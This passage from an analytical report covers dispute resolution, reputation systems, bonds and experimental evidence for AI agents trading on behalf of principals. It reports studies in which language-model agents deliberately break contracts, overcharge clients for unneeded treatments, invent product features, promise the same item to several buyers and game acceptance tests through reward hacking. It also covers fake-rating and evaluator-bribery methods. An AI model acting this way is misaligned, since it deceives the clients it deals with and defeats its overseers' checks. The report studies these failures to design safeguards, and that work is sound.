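The split is less clear for invented prices. One rule in the draft settles a dispute automatically if the delivery passed every programmed check, while another requires arbitrators for work that meets the formal requirements but is unfit for its purpose. A file with 1,000 well-formatted rows of invented prices falls under both rules. Stone also warns against presenting the procedure as a guarantee that a court will send the parties to arbitration.

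### Whether a court would enforce a machine's award

Since November 2025, the American Arbitration Association has offered an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone, provided both parties opt in. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), its developers trained it on past construction awards. The parties check its interpretation of their submissions, and a human arbitrator then reviews the proposed outcome, revises it if necessary and issues the award. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that it had not yet produced an award by March 2026.

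An arbitrator who leaves the decision to AI risks having the award annulled. Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec* describes what appears to be the first case in which a court set aside an award drafted by AI. The applicants had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim because they had missed a 90-day deadline. The arbitrator's reasoning relied mainly on cases and legal writings that did not exist. In 2026 the Québec Superior Court held that the arbitrator had in effect delegated the decision, annulled the award and ordered the parties to choose another arbitrator. The court did not forbid AI assistance, and using AI to draft the award would not by itself have been a reason to annul it if the arbitrator had verified the sources.

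The ruling may influence other countries because the Québec provision closely resembles Article V(1)(d) of the New York Convention, the treaty under which courts enforce foreign arbitration awards. That article lets a court refuse to enforce an award if the arbitration didn't follow the procedure the parties had agreed on. In the United States, *LaPaglia v. Valve* was the first case on whether an arbitrator who drafts with AI has outsourced the role, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026).

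In neither case had the parties knowingly chosen a model to decide alone. Parties who made that choice could hardly complain that no person decided, so their consent would remove part of the Québec court's objection. But it wouldn't resolve the court's doubt that AI can exercise discretion or its concern about public confidence in justice. Until a court rules on an agreement to let a model decide alone, the winner can't count on enforcing the award.

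Parties can rely less on enforcement by putting the money in escrow, since an AI judge's ruling then moves it without a court. Enforceability still matters if the loser sues to get the money back or if the winner is owed more than the escrow holds. The parties could also call the procedure expert determination, which the draft protocol *ADP* (2025) supports for technical disputes with objective measures. They would agree by contract to accept the finding, and an unpaid winner would sue for breach of that contract instead of asking a court to enforce an award.

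### Which trades can afford it

The association takes 60 to 75 days to decide an ordinary documents-only case. Akin's *International Arbitration* gives 30 to 45 days for the AI arbitrator, which would cut the time by 40 to 50 percent, but trials have reportedly cut it by only 20 to 25 percent. Even if the AI arbitrator took 30 to 45 days, the client in the price job would wait at least a month for a ruling.

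The cost is a bigger obstacle. Evenchik, Brauer and Martin (2025) note in *AAA-ICDR® Introduces AI Arbitrator to Streamline Construction Dispute Resolution* that small construction cases usually go to a single arbitrator for a fixed fee. Suppose the client has an 80 percent chance of winning and spends 2,000 dollars it can't recover on the fee and preparation. The table compares its expected gain with the filing fee under Stone's draft, which the winner gets back.

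| Amount in dispute | Expected gain from a $2,000 arbitration | Filing fee in Stone's draft | Who decides in Stone's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | −$1,920 | $10 | AI panel |
| $1,000 | −$1,200 | $100 | AI panel |
| $5,000 | $2,000 | $500 | Human panel |
| $50,000 | $38,000 | $1,000 | Human panel |

On these assumptions, arbitration is worth its cost only for claims above 2,500 dollars. The association says its AI arbitrator cuts costs by 35 to 45 percent, which would lower the threshold to between about 1,400 and 1,600 dollars. Arbitrators on Stone's human panels would receive only 2 percent of the job's value under the draft, or 100 dollars for a 5,000-dollar job. That seems cheap, but it may be hard to find qualified people who will read the evidence and rule within 24 hours for that fee.

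Human arbitration is therefore a workable fallback for jobs worth thousands of dollars, if the principals know who the other side is and have kept the terms and the evidence. The Legal Context Protocol similarly reserves its link to formal dispute procedures, *Level 4*, for complex, high-value agreements such as cross-border procurement. It calls resolving disputes afterwards uneconomic for large numbers of cheap trades and suggests checking the work before or around settlement.

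Even rare lawsuits can deter cheating by principals that trade often. Suppose losing a case costs the provider's principal 5,100 dollars: a 100-dollar refund and 5,000 dollars in legal costs. If inventing a file earns it 55 dollars more than honest work, one successful claim for every 92 invented files would make inventing them unprofitable. The client would spend 1,900 dollars more on the case than it recovered. But if it loses 80 dollars on each invented file, paying 100 dollars for something worth 20, the case is worth bringing as long as it prevents 24 more such purchases. A client that buys 1,000 files a year might well bring it. It could also combine 30 bad files from the same provider into one 3,000-dollar claim.

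Clients can also use high legal costs against honest providers. If a client threatens to sue over a good file, refunding 100 dollars is much cheaper for the provider than spending 5,000 to prove that the prices were real.

Cheaper procedures reduce that danger, but they also give a provider less to lose in a dispute. Under Stone's draft, a provider that lost a dispute over a 100-dollar job would forfeit the fee and pay the arbitrators about 2 dollars. Clients would have to dispute about 54 percent of invented files, and win, to deter providers from inventing them. But to prevent harassment, Stone suggests limiting each principal to disputing 0.5 percent of its transactions over 30 days. A client that made 1,000 purchases in that time could file only five disputes, even if it had received 50 invented files.

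Even a large judgment does not deter a principal with nothing to lose. A provider's owner can run the agent through a company with no assets and close the company after an adverse ruling. The client could then recover only money that the company had put up before the job began.

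## Reputation and bonds

A provider whose owner has nothing to lose in court may still want more work. If clients can see how it behaved on earlier jobs, it can lose future business by cheating. Clients can also demand a bond, which the provider forfeits if it is caught. Neither method shows whether the provider looked up the 1,000 prices, and neither works if nobody ever discovers the cheating. But even a small chance of discovery can be enough to deter cheating if the loss is large.

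### When future business keeps a provider honest

Suppose the provider has a chance β of getting another job after each one, and never works again once clients learn that it invented a file. It keeps the fee for that file, so inventing the prices earns it 55 dollars more than honest work. If clients discover an invented file with probability p, honesty pays better when

p × 40 × β/(1 − β) > 55

Here β/(1 − β) is the number of further jobs the provider can expect, at a profit of 40 dollars each. If clients discover every invented file, β has to be above 58 percent for the threat of losing those jobs to deter cheating. If they discover one in ten, β has to be above 93 percent, which means about 14 more jobs on average. The lost business replaces the penalty in the audit rule, and the provider doesn't have to lock up any money.

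Reputation doesn't deter fraud when a provider can open a new wallet and find just as much work the next day, because the provider loses nothing if it is caught. Clients can protect themselves by paying newcomers less or giving them only small jobs. But if clients discover one invented file in ten, starting over has to cost the provider $550 to deter fraud, which is the profit on about 14 jobs. Honest newcomers would lose the same amount, and many wouldn't bother to join.

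A provider can also gain more by cheating on one unusually large job than it would earn from all its future jobs. If β is 90 percent, the provider can expect nine more jobs and 360 dollars of profit. If a client then orders 10,000 prices for 1,000 dollars, inventing them saves the provider 550 dollars, so it gains by faking the order and disappearing, even if discovery is certain.

Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, combine both problems in one model. In each period, clients entrust an agent with a volume of business v, which grows with its rating and the depth of its track record. An honest agent earns a share f of v as its fee. A dishonest agent takes a larger share θ, pays a cost K to re-enter the market, and starts again with little business. If reputations change very slowly, the two choices are worth about

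honest: f × v/(1 − β)

dishonest: θ × v − K + the value of starting again

where β is now the weight the agent gives to the next period's income. In the paper's baseline, f is 6 percent and θ is 70 percent. Re-entry costs 5 percent of the largest possible volume, and a new identity attracts 1 percent of that volume. The table assumes that the largest volume is 10,000 dollars and that β is 0.9.

| Business entrusted to the agent | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating and starting again |
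|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $600 | $254 |
| $4,000 | $2,400 | $2,354 |
| $5,000 | $3,000 | $3,054 |
| $10,000 | $6,000 | $6,554 |

A small agent stays honest and a successful one cheats, because reputation increases what an agent can steal as well as what it would lose. When θ > f/(1 − β), cheating becomes relatively more tempting as reputation grows. At β = 0.95 the inequality reverses, and a good reputation makes the agent safer.

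The model assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation. This is more realistic for an agent that steals its clients' money than for one that puts guesses in a price file, because clients may never notice the guesses.

Gatta and colleagues also found that forcing an agent that cheats to start again under a new name is generally a stronger deterrent than letting it keep its damaged name, because the old name still carries part of its track record. New names are therefore less of a problem if newcomers get little business and build a reputation slowly.

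A stake, a bond proportional to the business entrusted to the agent, also helps. If the agent in the table has to stake 10 percent, and locking up the stake costs 3 percent of it per period, honesty pays better even at 10,000 dollars. But the stake makes honest business less profitable, so honest agents in the model have less reason to invest in quality.

### What the public registries record

ERC-8004, a draft Ethereum standard, aims to let agents look up a stranger's record before they hire it. It launched on Ethereum in January 2026 and specifies three registries:

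- The identity registry gives each agent a numbered token that links to a file describing the agent and its services.
- The reputation registry stores feedback, which consists of a number, two free-form labels for what it measures, and an optional link to a longer review.
- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work.

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the identity and feedback records on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found no validation registry in operation, so clients could rely only on the identity and feedback registries.

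| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybil identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of submitting a rating | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |

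Most of the registrations are placeholders. On Ethereum, 53 percent of agents never linked to a file. More than 49,000 registrations, almost all on BNB Smart Chain, use the same stock description of a trading agent. Xiong and colleagues checked whether each file declared a service, not whether the service worked, so the share of usable agents may be even lower.

The registry blocks ratings from an agent's owner and authorised operators but accepts them from any other wallet, including others the owner holds. Reviewers don't have to show that they hired the agent. Depending on the blockchain, 98.7 to 100 percent of the feedback included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. On Base, 94 percent of reviewers made no payments of the kind x402 uses during the study period.

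The numbers also lack a common scale. Some reviewers rate agents from 0 to 5, others from 0 to 100, and others enter an agent's revenue in dollars. Even entries labeled "review" use both the 5-point and the 100-point scale.

If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, a single new rating of

(n + 1)τ − nm

moves the average to any chosen value τ. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that down to zero. A cap of 100 would stop such extreme values, but most agents have so few ratings that the median agent would need only one extra score of 100 to reach an average of 90. On Base that costs about a quarter of a cent. The median agent there with traceable income had received 70 cents, so even these tiny businesses are worth the cost of a fake rating.

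The standard warns that averaging over all reviewers invites Sybil manipulation. It leaves filtering to outside rating services, but these would have to rely on the same unsupported reviews.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagging reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder doesn't prove common control, since a platform might fund wallets for unrelated customers, but the behaviour of some groups is hard to explain any other way. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave a score of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of those wallets never made another transaction. On BNB Smart Chain, 20 wallets with the same funder wrote about three quarters of all feedback.

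Fake reviews raised some agents' scores and lowered others'. Among agents with both flagged and unflagged reviews, removing those flagged as fake typically lowered an agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. On Ethereum, scores were most inflated for agents with a valid file and a declared service, the ones clients are most likely to hire.

Reviews that claimed a proof of payment were no more trustworthy than reviews without any evidence. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 92.6 percent of each kind. The registry doesn't check the proof, so a reviewer can write anything in that field.

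Even an honest review may not help in judging an agent's ability at a particular kind of work if it doesn't identify the job. Sun and colleagues read feedback files from a narrow sample covering 12 agents, and none of the files identified the job. Only two referred to a payment, and one of those named the wrong blockchain. In a local test, the registry software accepted a consistent record of a paid task, but it also accepted seven records in which the link to the task, the output or the payment was wrong or missing.

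Xiong and colleagues recommend that each review point to a settled payment or an attested task. This would make fake reviews more expensive, but perhaps not by much, because a provider could hire itself from a second wallet, pay itself 100 dollars and leave a positive review, losing only the fees. About a fifth of x402 payments on Base are already circular in this way.

Using the median instead of the average would stop one extreme rating from deciding the score, but would protect only agents with mostly honest reviews. On Base, 93 percent of the feedback came from flagged reviewers. The paper also suggests limiting each funder's influence, which would work until operators learned to use separate funders.

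A previous owner may have earned an agent's good record. The agent's identity is a transferable token, so a provider that is about to close can sell it and its reviews to someone who plans to cheat.

### Penalties based on complaints

A platform that controls its own accounts can do more with reputation, even if it can't tell which sellers are lying. Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, propose a penalty that depends only on complaints. Some misled buyers complain, and a few satisfied ones do so by mistake. Let D be a seller's complaint rate and r its reputation, from 0 to 1. In each round the reputation recovers a little and then falls by

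c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

The threshold τ is slightly above the usual rate of mistaken complaints, so an honest seller normally loses nothing. The constant c sets the overall severity of the penalty, and the term λr makes it harsher for trusted sellers, on the assumption that buyers scrutinise them less and so report fewer of their lies.

In the paper's test, τ was about 7.5 percent and λ about 3.6. A seller with a complaint rate of 5 percent would lose nothing, while one with a rate of 20 percent would pay for the roughly 12.5 percentage points above τ. For the same excess, a seller with a perfect reputation would pay about 4.6 times as much as one with no reputation.

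The test simulated a market with 30 merchants and products from real catalogues. Four AI models played the merchants: Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all well behind today's best. Each merchant saw some of its product's real features and its rivals' listings, then wrote its own listing. In a preliminary test, telling the models to list only real features did little to reduce fabrication. When the prompt also pressed them to beat their rivals, they still had fabrication rates of 63 to 80 percent.

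The new penalty did not reduce honest merchants' sales, whereas a flat penalty for every complaint reduced them by 9 percent. But the penalty alone barely changed what dishonest merchants wrote. Their listings improved only when the software also added a note to their prompts after their reputation fell. The note said that the merchant's last change to its listing had caused the fall in its rating and sales, and that it should reverse that change.

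When the note stayed in the prompt for the remaining rounds, fabrication fell by about 60 percentage points for Gemma and Llama, which fabricated the most, and by 17 and 34 points for the other two models. A neutral note of the same length made almost no difference.

Yang and colleagues interpret this as self-interested honesty, because there is no mention of honesty in the note and merchants that lost no reputation kept inventing features. But the note is still an instruction to the merchant. The operator of an open marketplace doesn't write its sellers' prompts, and a principal that profits from false claims has no reason to add the note. Merchants received the note under every penalty in the main comparison, so the results don't show how well the new penalty would protect buyers without it.

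The method also depends on buyers noticing when they have been misled. Someone who buys a "waterproof" jacket will find out when it rains, but the client in the price job may never learn that a price was made up. In the paper's calculations, deterrence collapses when misled buyers complain barely more often than satisfied ones.

The simulated merchants could not escape a bad rating by opening a new account. Yang and colleagues did not test colluding merchants or a live market. A rival with enough Sybil identities could file false complaints until an honest seller passed the threshold.

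### Bonds for evaluators

A bond remains in place even if its owner takes a new name. A provider's bond must be large enough to cover the penalty given by the audit rule. Evaluators may need bonds too, because a provider that can't pass an honest check may try to bribe them.

Bribing an evaluator who has posted no bond costs at most what the evaluator expects to earn from future work. For an evaluator with a new identity, that amount is close to zero, however much money the escrow holds. ERC-8183 allows a single evaluator with no bond.

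Sun and colleagues calculate how large a bond has to be when a job needs approval from t members of a randomly chosen committee. Let b be each evaluator's bond and q the chance that an evaluator who votes falsely loses it. A false vote then costs the evaluator qb on average, and nobody will sell one for less. The provider has to buy t votes, so a bribe is unprofitable if the total cost tqb is more than its gain g from the fraud. Each bond must therefore satisfy

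b > g/(tq)

In the price job, g is at most 100 dollars. If payment needs two approvals and one in ten false votes leads to a penalty, each evaluator must put up more than 500 dollars for a 100-dollar job. If only one in a hundred false votes leads to a penalty, each must put up more than 5,000 dollars.

An evaluator's bond must back only one job, because the evaluator can lose it only once. The money taken as a penalty must not return to the group behind the fraud, and the penalty must apply even when the fraud succeeds. UMA's token vote fines the minority, so bribed voters are not fined if they win.

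Honest evaluators need to be paid for the risk of being penalized by mistake. If the procedure wrongly takes an honest evaluator's 500-dollar bond in 1 percent of jobs, the evaluator loses an average of 5 dollars per job. A committee of three would have to charge 15 dollars per job to cover that risk, on top of the cost of checking the file.

The formula is least useful for jobs whose quality is a matter of judgment, where clients most need evaluators, because punishing a false vote requires showing that it was false. In the price job, a later audit might find supplier pages that contradict the file. But if the job was to write a helpful report, an evaluator that took a bribe can say that it found the report helpful, and nobody can prove otherwise. Sun and colleagues note that for such tasks there may be no evidence to support any positive value of q, and if q is zero, no bond is large enough.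 The platform could instead punish evaluators who disagree with a second committee, but the evaluators would then try to predict the other votes, as UMA's voters do.

The formula also covers only false approvals. Suppose an evaluator is 98 percent sure that the price file is good and earns the same fee whatever it decides. If it approves, it has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, and if it is wrong, a 10 percent chance of losing 500 dollars. Approving therefore costs it 1 dollar on average, while rejecting costs it nothing if rejection carries no penalty. An evaluator that cares only about money will reject any file it doubts at all, and honest providers won't get paid.

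If the platform detected and punished false rejections just as often, rejecting this file would cost the evaluator 49 dollars on average, and the evaluator would approve any file that was more likely good than bad. But the provider would then have to prove that its work was good, which is as hard as proving that an approval was false. Sun and colleagues suggest appeals with a limited cost, or another way to verify the work. Under ERC-8183 a rejection is final, so either would have to happen before the evaluator's rejection reaches the contract.

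## Whether agents keep their agreements in experiments

The audit rates and bonds calculated so far assume a provider that cheats whenever it would profit. A language model may cheat less often because its training rewarded it for following instructions, or it may interpret an instruction to make money as permission to cheat. Several research groups have given models deals they could break or misrepresent and counted how often the models did so.

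### Contracts that nobody enforces

*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja and Zimmermann, 2026) introduces ContractSim, a simulation of a catering business. A client agent orders pizza, pasta and soup, and a provider agent makes them from mozzarella, basil and tomatoes. The agents negotiate in ordinary language for up to 50 rounds, then carry out the contract over 11 weeks that alternate between payment (six weeks) and production (five weeks). In the harder versions, ingredient prices jump, deliveries fall short and stock spoils, and only the provider sees this happen. Both sides see every payment and every dish delivered. No court or escrow punishes a breach, and the agents can't talk after they sign.

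The test covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The basic prompt told each model to maximise its own payoff.

The models signed contracts in 159 of 162 negotiations, but they were less good at judging what they had agreed to. In about 15 percent of cases, a model accepted a deal that left it worse off than no deal. In one of the two most unpredictable versions, only three of the nine pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides on average. A simple program that opens with a high demand and gradually concedes did better. About 23 percent of the contracts also had less than a 95 percent chance of being fulfilled even if both sides tried. The models could have added clauses for bad luck, such as carrying a shortfall over to the next delivery, but they seldom did unless the prompt suggested it. Even then, the clauses did little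 to make the contracts easier to fulfil.

To study compliance separately, Sajja and Zimmermann replaced the models' own contracts with 180 synthetic ones and had each model play against simple programs. The table shows how often each model broke the contract first when playing a program that complied until the other side breached.

| Model | Broke first as client | Deliberate | Broke first as provider | Deliberate |
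|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 27% | 90% | 42% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 44% | 96% | 16% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 95% | 29% | 50% |

A program that did its best to comply was never the first to break an agreement as client, and as provider it was first in 2.8 percent of games, because of bad luck. The "deliberate" columns give the share of breaches in which the model knowingly underperformed for profit. Another model, Claude Opus 5.5, made these judgments in a single pass from the recorded reasoning. There was no usable reasoning for 63 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 162 breaches as client, so its 95 percent deliberate share is less certain than it looks. Most of Gemini's breaches as provider were planning failures, such as running out of ingredients or cash.

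As client, GPT-5.6 Sol usually paid until it had all the food and then withheld the last payment, which earned it about 22 dollars more than the compliant program. This is the same problem as the last lot in a price job paid by instalments, and escrow would solve it. In one recorded case, Claude Opus 5 as provider delivered until the remaining payments no longer covered its ingredients, and then stopped. Escrow could return the client's money for the missing dishes but couldn't make the provider cook them.

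In the unpredictable versions, the models were the first to break a contract about as often when it had a 95 percent chance of being fulfilled as when it had a 55 percent chance, so the difficulty of fulfilling the contracts doesn't explain the breaches.

Breach rates fell sharply, to between 2.8 and 13.1 percent, when the prompt prohibited breaking the contract first or told the model that it would deal with the same partner again. With both additions, the models' payoffs as clients fell towards that of the compliant program, and as providers they earned much less than that program. A principal that tells its agent to keep its agreements therefore gives up some profit, at least in a market where nobody punishes breaches.

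The story around the contract also affected how often agents broke it, which is a reason not to rely on any single rate. Sajja and Zimmermann reran one of the most unpredictable versions, a catering contract, as hotel-cleaning and AI-hosting contracts with the same rules and larger sums. Across both roles and all partners, Claude Opus 5 was the first to break the agreement in 32 percent of eligible catering games, 44 percent of cleaning games and 57 percent of hosting games. Gemini's rate stayed between 23 and 27 percent.

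### Sellers that know more than their clients

A ContractSim client can count the pizzas, but the client in the price job is more like a car owner who can't tell whether the car needed the repair on the mechanic's bill. Economists call such services credence goods.

*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) and *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) used the same game to study them. Four providers compete for four clients. Each client is equally likely to have a serious or a minor problem, and only the providers know which. A cheap treatment costs the provider 2 and solves only minor problems, while an expensive one costs 6 and solves both kinds. A solved problem is worth 10 to the client and an unsolved one is worth nothing. A client that hires nobody gets 1.6. The provider can give the cheap treatment for a serious problem,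 give the expensive one for a minor problem, or bill for the expensive one after giving the cheap one.

Erlei had Claude 3.5 Sonnet play both clients and providers for a single round, in 40 simulated markets for each set of conditions. Every client hired a provider when the rules made providers liable, meaning that they had to solve the client's problem, and no client did otherwise. The clients' distrust made sense, since providers with no stated objective, or with instructions to maximise their own payoff, planned to cheat whenever the rules allowed it. The experiment asked each provider what it would do for every client, including those that hired no one. People did better without any rule, with about 65 percent of human clients hiring a provider and only 15 to 20 percent of human providers choosing to overcharge.

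Erlei and Meub used the newer GPT-5.1 and let the same agents meet for 16 rounds, in 15 markets per condition. Competition pushed prices down, so clients now took part. The table shows how often clients with a serious problem got the cheap treatment. "Visible" means the client could verify which treatment it got, so the provider had to charge the matching price. "Reputation" means a client could recognise providers it had used before. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment by other researchers.

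| Provider's stated objective | No rule | Reputation | Visible | Visible, with reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Own payoff | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Fairness to the client | 2% | 5% | under 1% | 2% |
| Combined payoff | 6% | 3% | 3% | 13% |
| People | 73% | 64% | 53% | 36% |

One sentence in the prompt changed how often the models cheated from nearly always to almost never, while the rules that help people had little effect on the models. Reputation even hurt the clients of self-interested providers. In markets without visible treatments, those clients together earned 55 over the 16 rounds when they could recognise providers and 160 when they couldn't. They would have earned 102 by staying out of the market, but they kept hiring because the prices were low.

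With no stated objective and no reputation, making the treatment visible cut the share of possible gains that the market achieved from 47 percent to 9 percent. In theory, visibility should have solved the problem, because clients should prefer providers that make the same profit on either treatment, and competition should drive the rest out. A provider that charges 3 for the cheap treatment and 7 for the expensive one, for example, makes a profit of 1 on either and gains nothing by giving the wrong one. But the model providers rarely set prices this way, and the model clients looked for low prices instead of equal profits.

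In this game, "verifiable" means only that the client can check what the provider did, not whether it was what the client needed. A cryptographic proof of which model ran has the same limit.

Providers that aimed for the highest combined payoff were honest but often charged too little, and when treatments weren't visible they lost money on average, which no business could sustain. Erlei's experiments with people suggest a more practical use of stated objectives. Many human providers who could delegate to a model chose to have it maximise the combined payoff. When clients could see that choice, they favoured those providers and the market became much more efficient, but the gain disappeared without disclosure. In an open market, a client would also need proof that the agent runs with the objective its owner discloses.

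### Goods sold twice or misdescribed

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) built a simulated second-hand market that keeps its own record of each item's owner and condition, so they could compare what sellers promised with what they actually had. They ran three markets of 100 agents for 30 simulated days. They then ran copies of each market for another week, with one of five models controlling the same 20 agents in each copy. They tested each model under ordinary instructions, deadlines, and instructions to exploit other traders, for 45 runs in all.

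Wang and colleagues tracked six types of failure:

- overstating an item's condition
- listing an item the seller doesn't own
- promising one item to several buyers
- trying to confirm a trade before inspection or delivery is due
- sharing personal details or moving the deal off the platform
- making false claims about reputation

The ordinary instructions required agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. The table shows the share of sellers' agreed trades that the platform recorded as complete even though the item was unavailable or in worse condition than described.

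| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 15% | 16% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 18% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 20% | 41% |
| All five | 15% | 33% |

Under ordinary instructions, outright lies seldom resulted in a completed sale. Across all the runs, only two overstated descriptions and seven listings of items the seller never had did so, compared with 58 cases in which a seller had promised one item to several buyers. The platform doesn't reserve an item when a seller accepts an offer, so carelessness could account for many of these double promises. Instructions that set deadlines made the problem worse, though they didn't ask anyone to break a rule. Attempts to promise an item twice rose by half, from 71 to 107, while agreed trades rose by about a third, from 1,457 to 1,921.

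The models differed much more when they were told to cheat. GPT-5.4 tried to overstate an item's condition twice under ordinary instructions and 677 times when told to exploit others. GPT-5.5 tried four times under ordinary instructions and three times when told to exploit others. A low rate under ordinary instructions is therefore a poor guide to what an agent will do for a dishonest principal. GPT-5.4 mini's rate also barely changed, but that didn't make it safer, since it listed items it didn't own 22 times under each set of instructions.

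### Penalties that depend on perfect proof

Agents are more often honest when cheating can cost them money. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) simulated an online shop in which sellers choose both the real and the advertised quality of their goods. A seller earns 4 dollars by honestly selling a high-quality item and 6 dollars by selling a low-quality item as high-quality. In one version, only ratings discourage cheating. In the other, a seller can also attach a warranty by putting 8 dollars in escrow. A buyer who pays 1 dollar to challenge the item receives the 8 dollars if the seller lied.

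A seller that lies about a warranted item expects to earn 6 − 8q dollars, where q is the chance of a challenge. Once q exceeds 25 percent, lying earns less on average than selling high-quality goods honestly. With warranties available, the average number of counterfeit sales per run fell from 45.8 to 14.0, even though total sales rose from 357 to 462. Buyers and sellers both did better with warranties.

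Lei and colleagues ran each condition five times with GPT-4o, which is far behind current models, so the direction of the effect is more useful than its size. The warranty also worked less well when messages among the sellers warned of a price war. Sellers then averaged 8.0 counterfeit sales with warranties and 9.8 without, a difference well within the variation between runs. When the messages described higher platform fees instead, the warranty reduced counterfeit sales to zero.

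A challenge in this market always reveals a good's true quality. If it exposed a fake only half the time, buyers would have to challenge half of the warranted goods instead of a quarter. The price job is even harder because an audit can also wrongly fail an honest file.

Wang and colleagues make a similar assumption when they estimate what inspections would achieve. Without inspections, instructions to exploit others raised a tested agent's average earnings from $20 to $33 a week. If every available inspection exposed the problem and the buyer then refused the item, the same instructions would raise earnings only from $17.65 to $18.18. The calculation compares each item with the simulator's own record of its condition, and outside a simulation somebody would have to make such a record.

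*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) introduces CT-Bench, a board game in which two agents cross a grid of red and blue squares and give up a chip of the matching colour for each step. One agent starts with red chips and the other with blue, so they often need each other's help. In the version that tests commitment, an agent promises to supply the chips for some of its partner's later steps, but nothing forces it to keep the promise.

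The six models broke 32 percent of these promises on average, from 1 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94 percent for the small Qwen-3-30B. Some broke them because they had run out of chips. All six models are fairly old, and each played only against a copy of itself, so the range is more informative than the average.

Wyse and colleagues then let the agents negotiate a contract before the game. In one version, a program stored the agreed squares and transferred the chips automatically, and an agent that didn't have the chips it had promised scored zero. In another, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and an AI judge reread the negotiation at every turn and decided whether it covered the move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both reached the goal 61 percent of the time without a contract, 79 percent with the coded contract and 46 percent with the ordinary-language contract.

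The last result seems to have been poor because agents with the ordinary-language contract made fewer further deals, apparently thinking the contract already gave them what they needed. The judge's rulings and the contracts' coverage don't seem to be the reason, since Wyse and colleagues found the rulings highly accurate and both kinds of contract covered about the same number of squares. In the price job, a client might similarly skip an audit because it overestimates what a vague promise of "current prices" covers.

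The coded contract works because the game software records every move and controls every chip. The experiment therefore tests whether agents can agree on useful terms when the problem of verifying performance is already solved. The liability rule in the credence-goods game also avoids the need for verification, since the software removes the provider's option to leave a problem unsolved. Sajja and Zimmermann place CoopEval, a 2026 benchmark by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, among work that treats contracts as conditional transfers of reward. Such transfers also require a way to establish whether the condition holds.

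### From simulations to real trades

No model in these simulations could lose its principal's money, and some prompts invited cheating. A model told that its only goal is its own payoff, in what looks like a game, may treat a breach as a legal move. The credence-goods prompts also told models to pretend to be participants and stay in character. But such prompts can't explain all of the cheating, because GPT-5.1 cheated about as much with no stated objective as when told to maximise its payoff, and the BazaarBench sellers promised items twice despite instructions to be honest.

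Only one of the experiments here had real stakes, and they didn't make the model honest. Erlei told Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it was playing for a real person and that its choices would affect what other real people earned. When told to maximise its own side's payoff, the model still always chose the cheap treatment if no liability rule applied.

There is little evidence from real markets. In Project Deal, which Anthropic described in April 2026, agents traded real goods for their users for a week. According to Wang and colleagues, it examined how the choice of model affected users' deals. It neither checked sellers' claims against records of what they owned nor put agents under pressure to cheat, so it can't provide a real-world breach rate to compare with the simulated ones.

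Even a rough rate would be useful to a client deciding whether to check at all. In the price job, a real file is worth 150 dollars to the client and an invented one 20. If a share s of providers invent their files, a client that pays 100 dollars and never checks gains an average of

50 − 130s

dollars per job, which is positive as long as s is below about 38 percent. If providers invented files as often as the models broke first in the catering game, the client would gain 29 dollars a job from Gemini 3.6 Flash and 12 dollars from GPT-5.6 Sol, and lose 4 dollars with Claude Opus 5. At the 2.8 to 13.1 percent that Sajja and Zimmermann measured after changing the prompt, it would gain between 33 and 46 dollars.

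These figures only illustrate the scale, because breaking a catering contract isn't the same as inventing data, and the models' ranking changes with the role. Claude Opus 5 was the model least likely to break the agreement first as client, and the most likely as provider. However, the figures do suggest that a client could learn something valuable from the provider's prompt. The client normally can't see the prompt, but attested hardware could show that the agent runs a particular model with a particular instruction to keep its agreements. The client would still need assurance that nobody gives the agent different orders after the job begins.

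## Whether agents fake the evidence of finished work

A provider can pass an acceptance test without doing the job the test is meant to check. When an AI model earns a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the score, researchers call it reward hacking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for the research institute MIRI, traces the problem to training. Developers can't measure helpfulness or good code directly, so they reward things that usually go with them, such as high user ratings and passed tests. Training then strengthens whatever behavior earned the reward, including tricks.

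The evidence and the work can come apart in four ways, which call for different remedies.

| Gap | Example in the price job | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The provider reads a price per box as a price per item | Looking up the row again |
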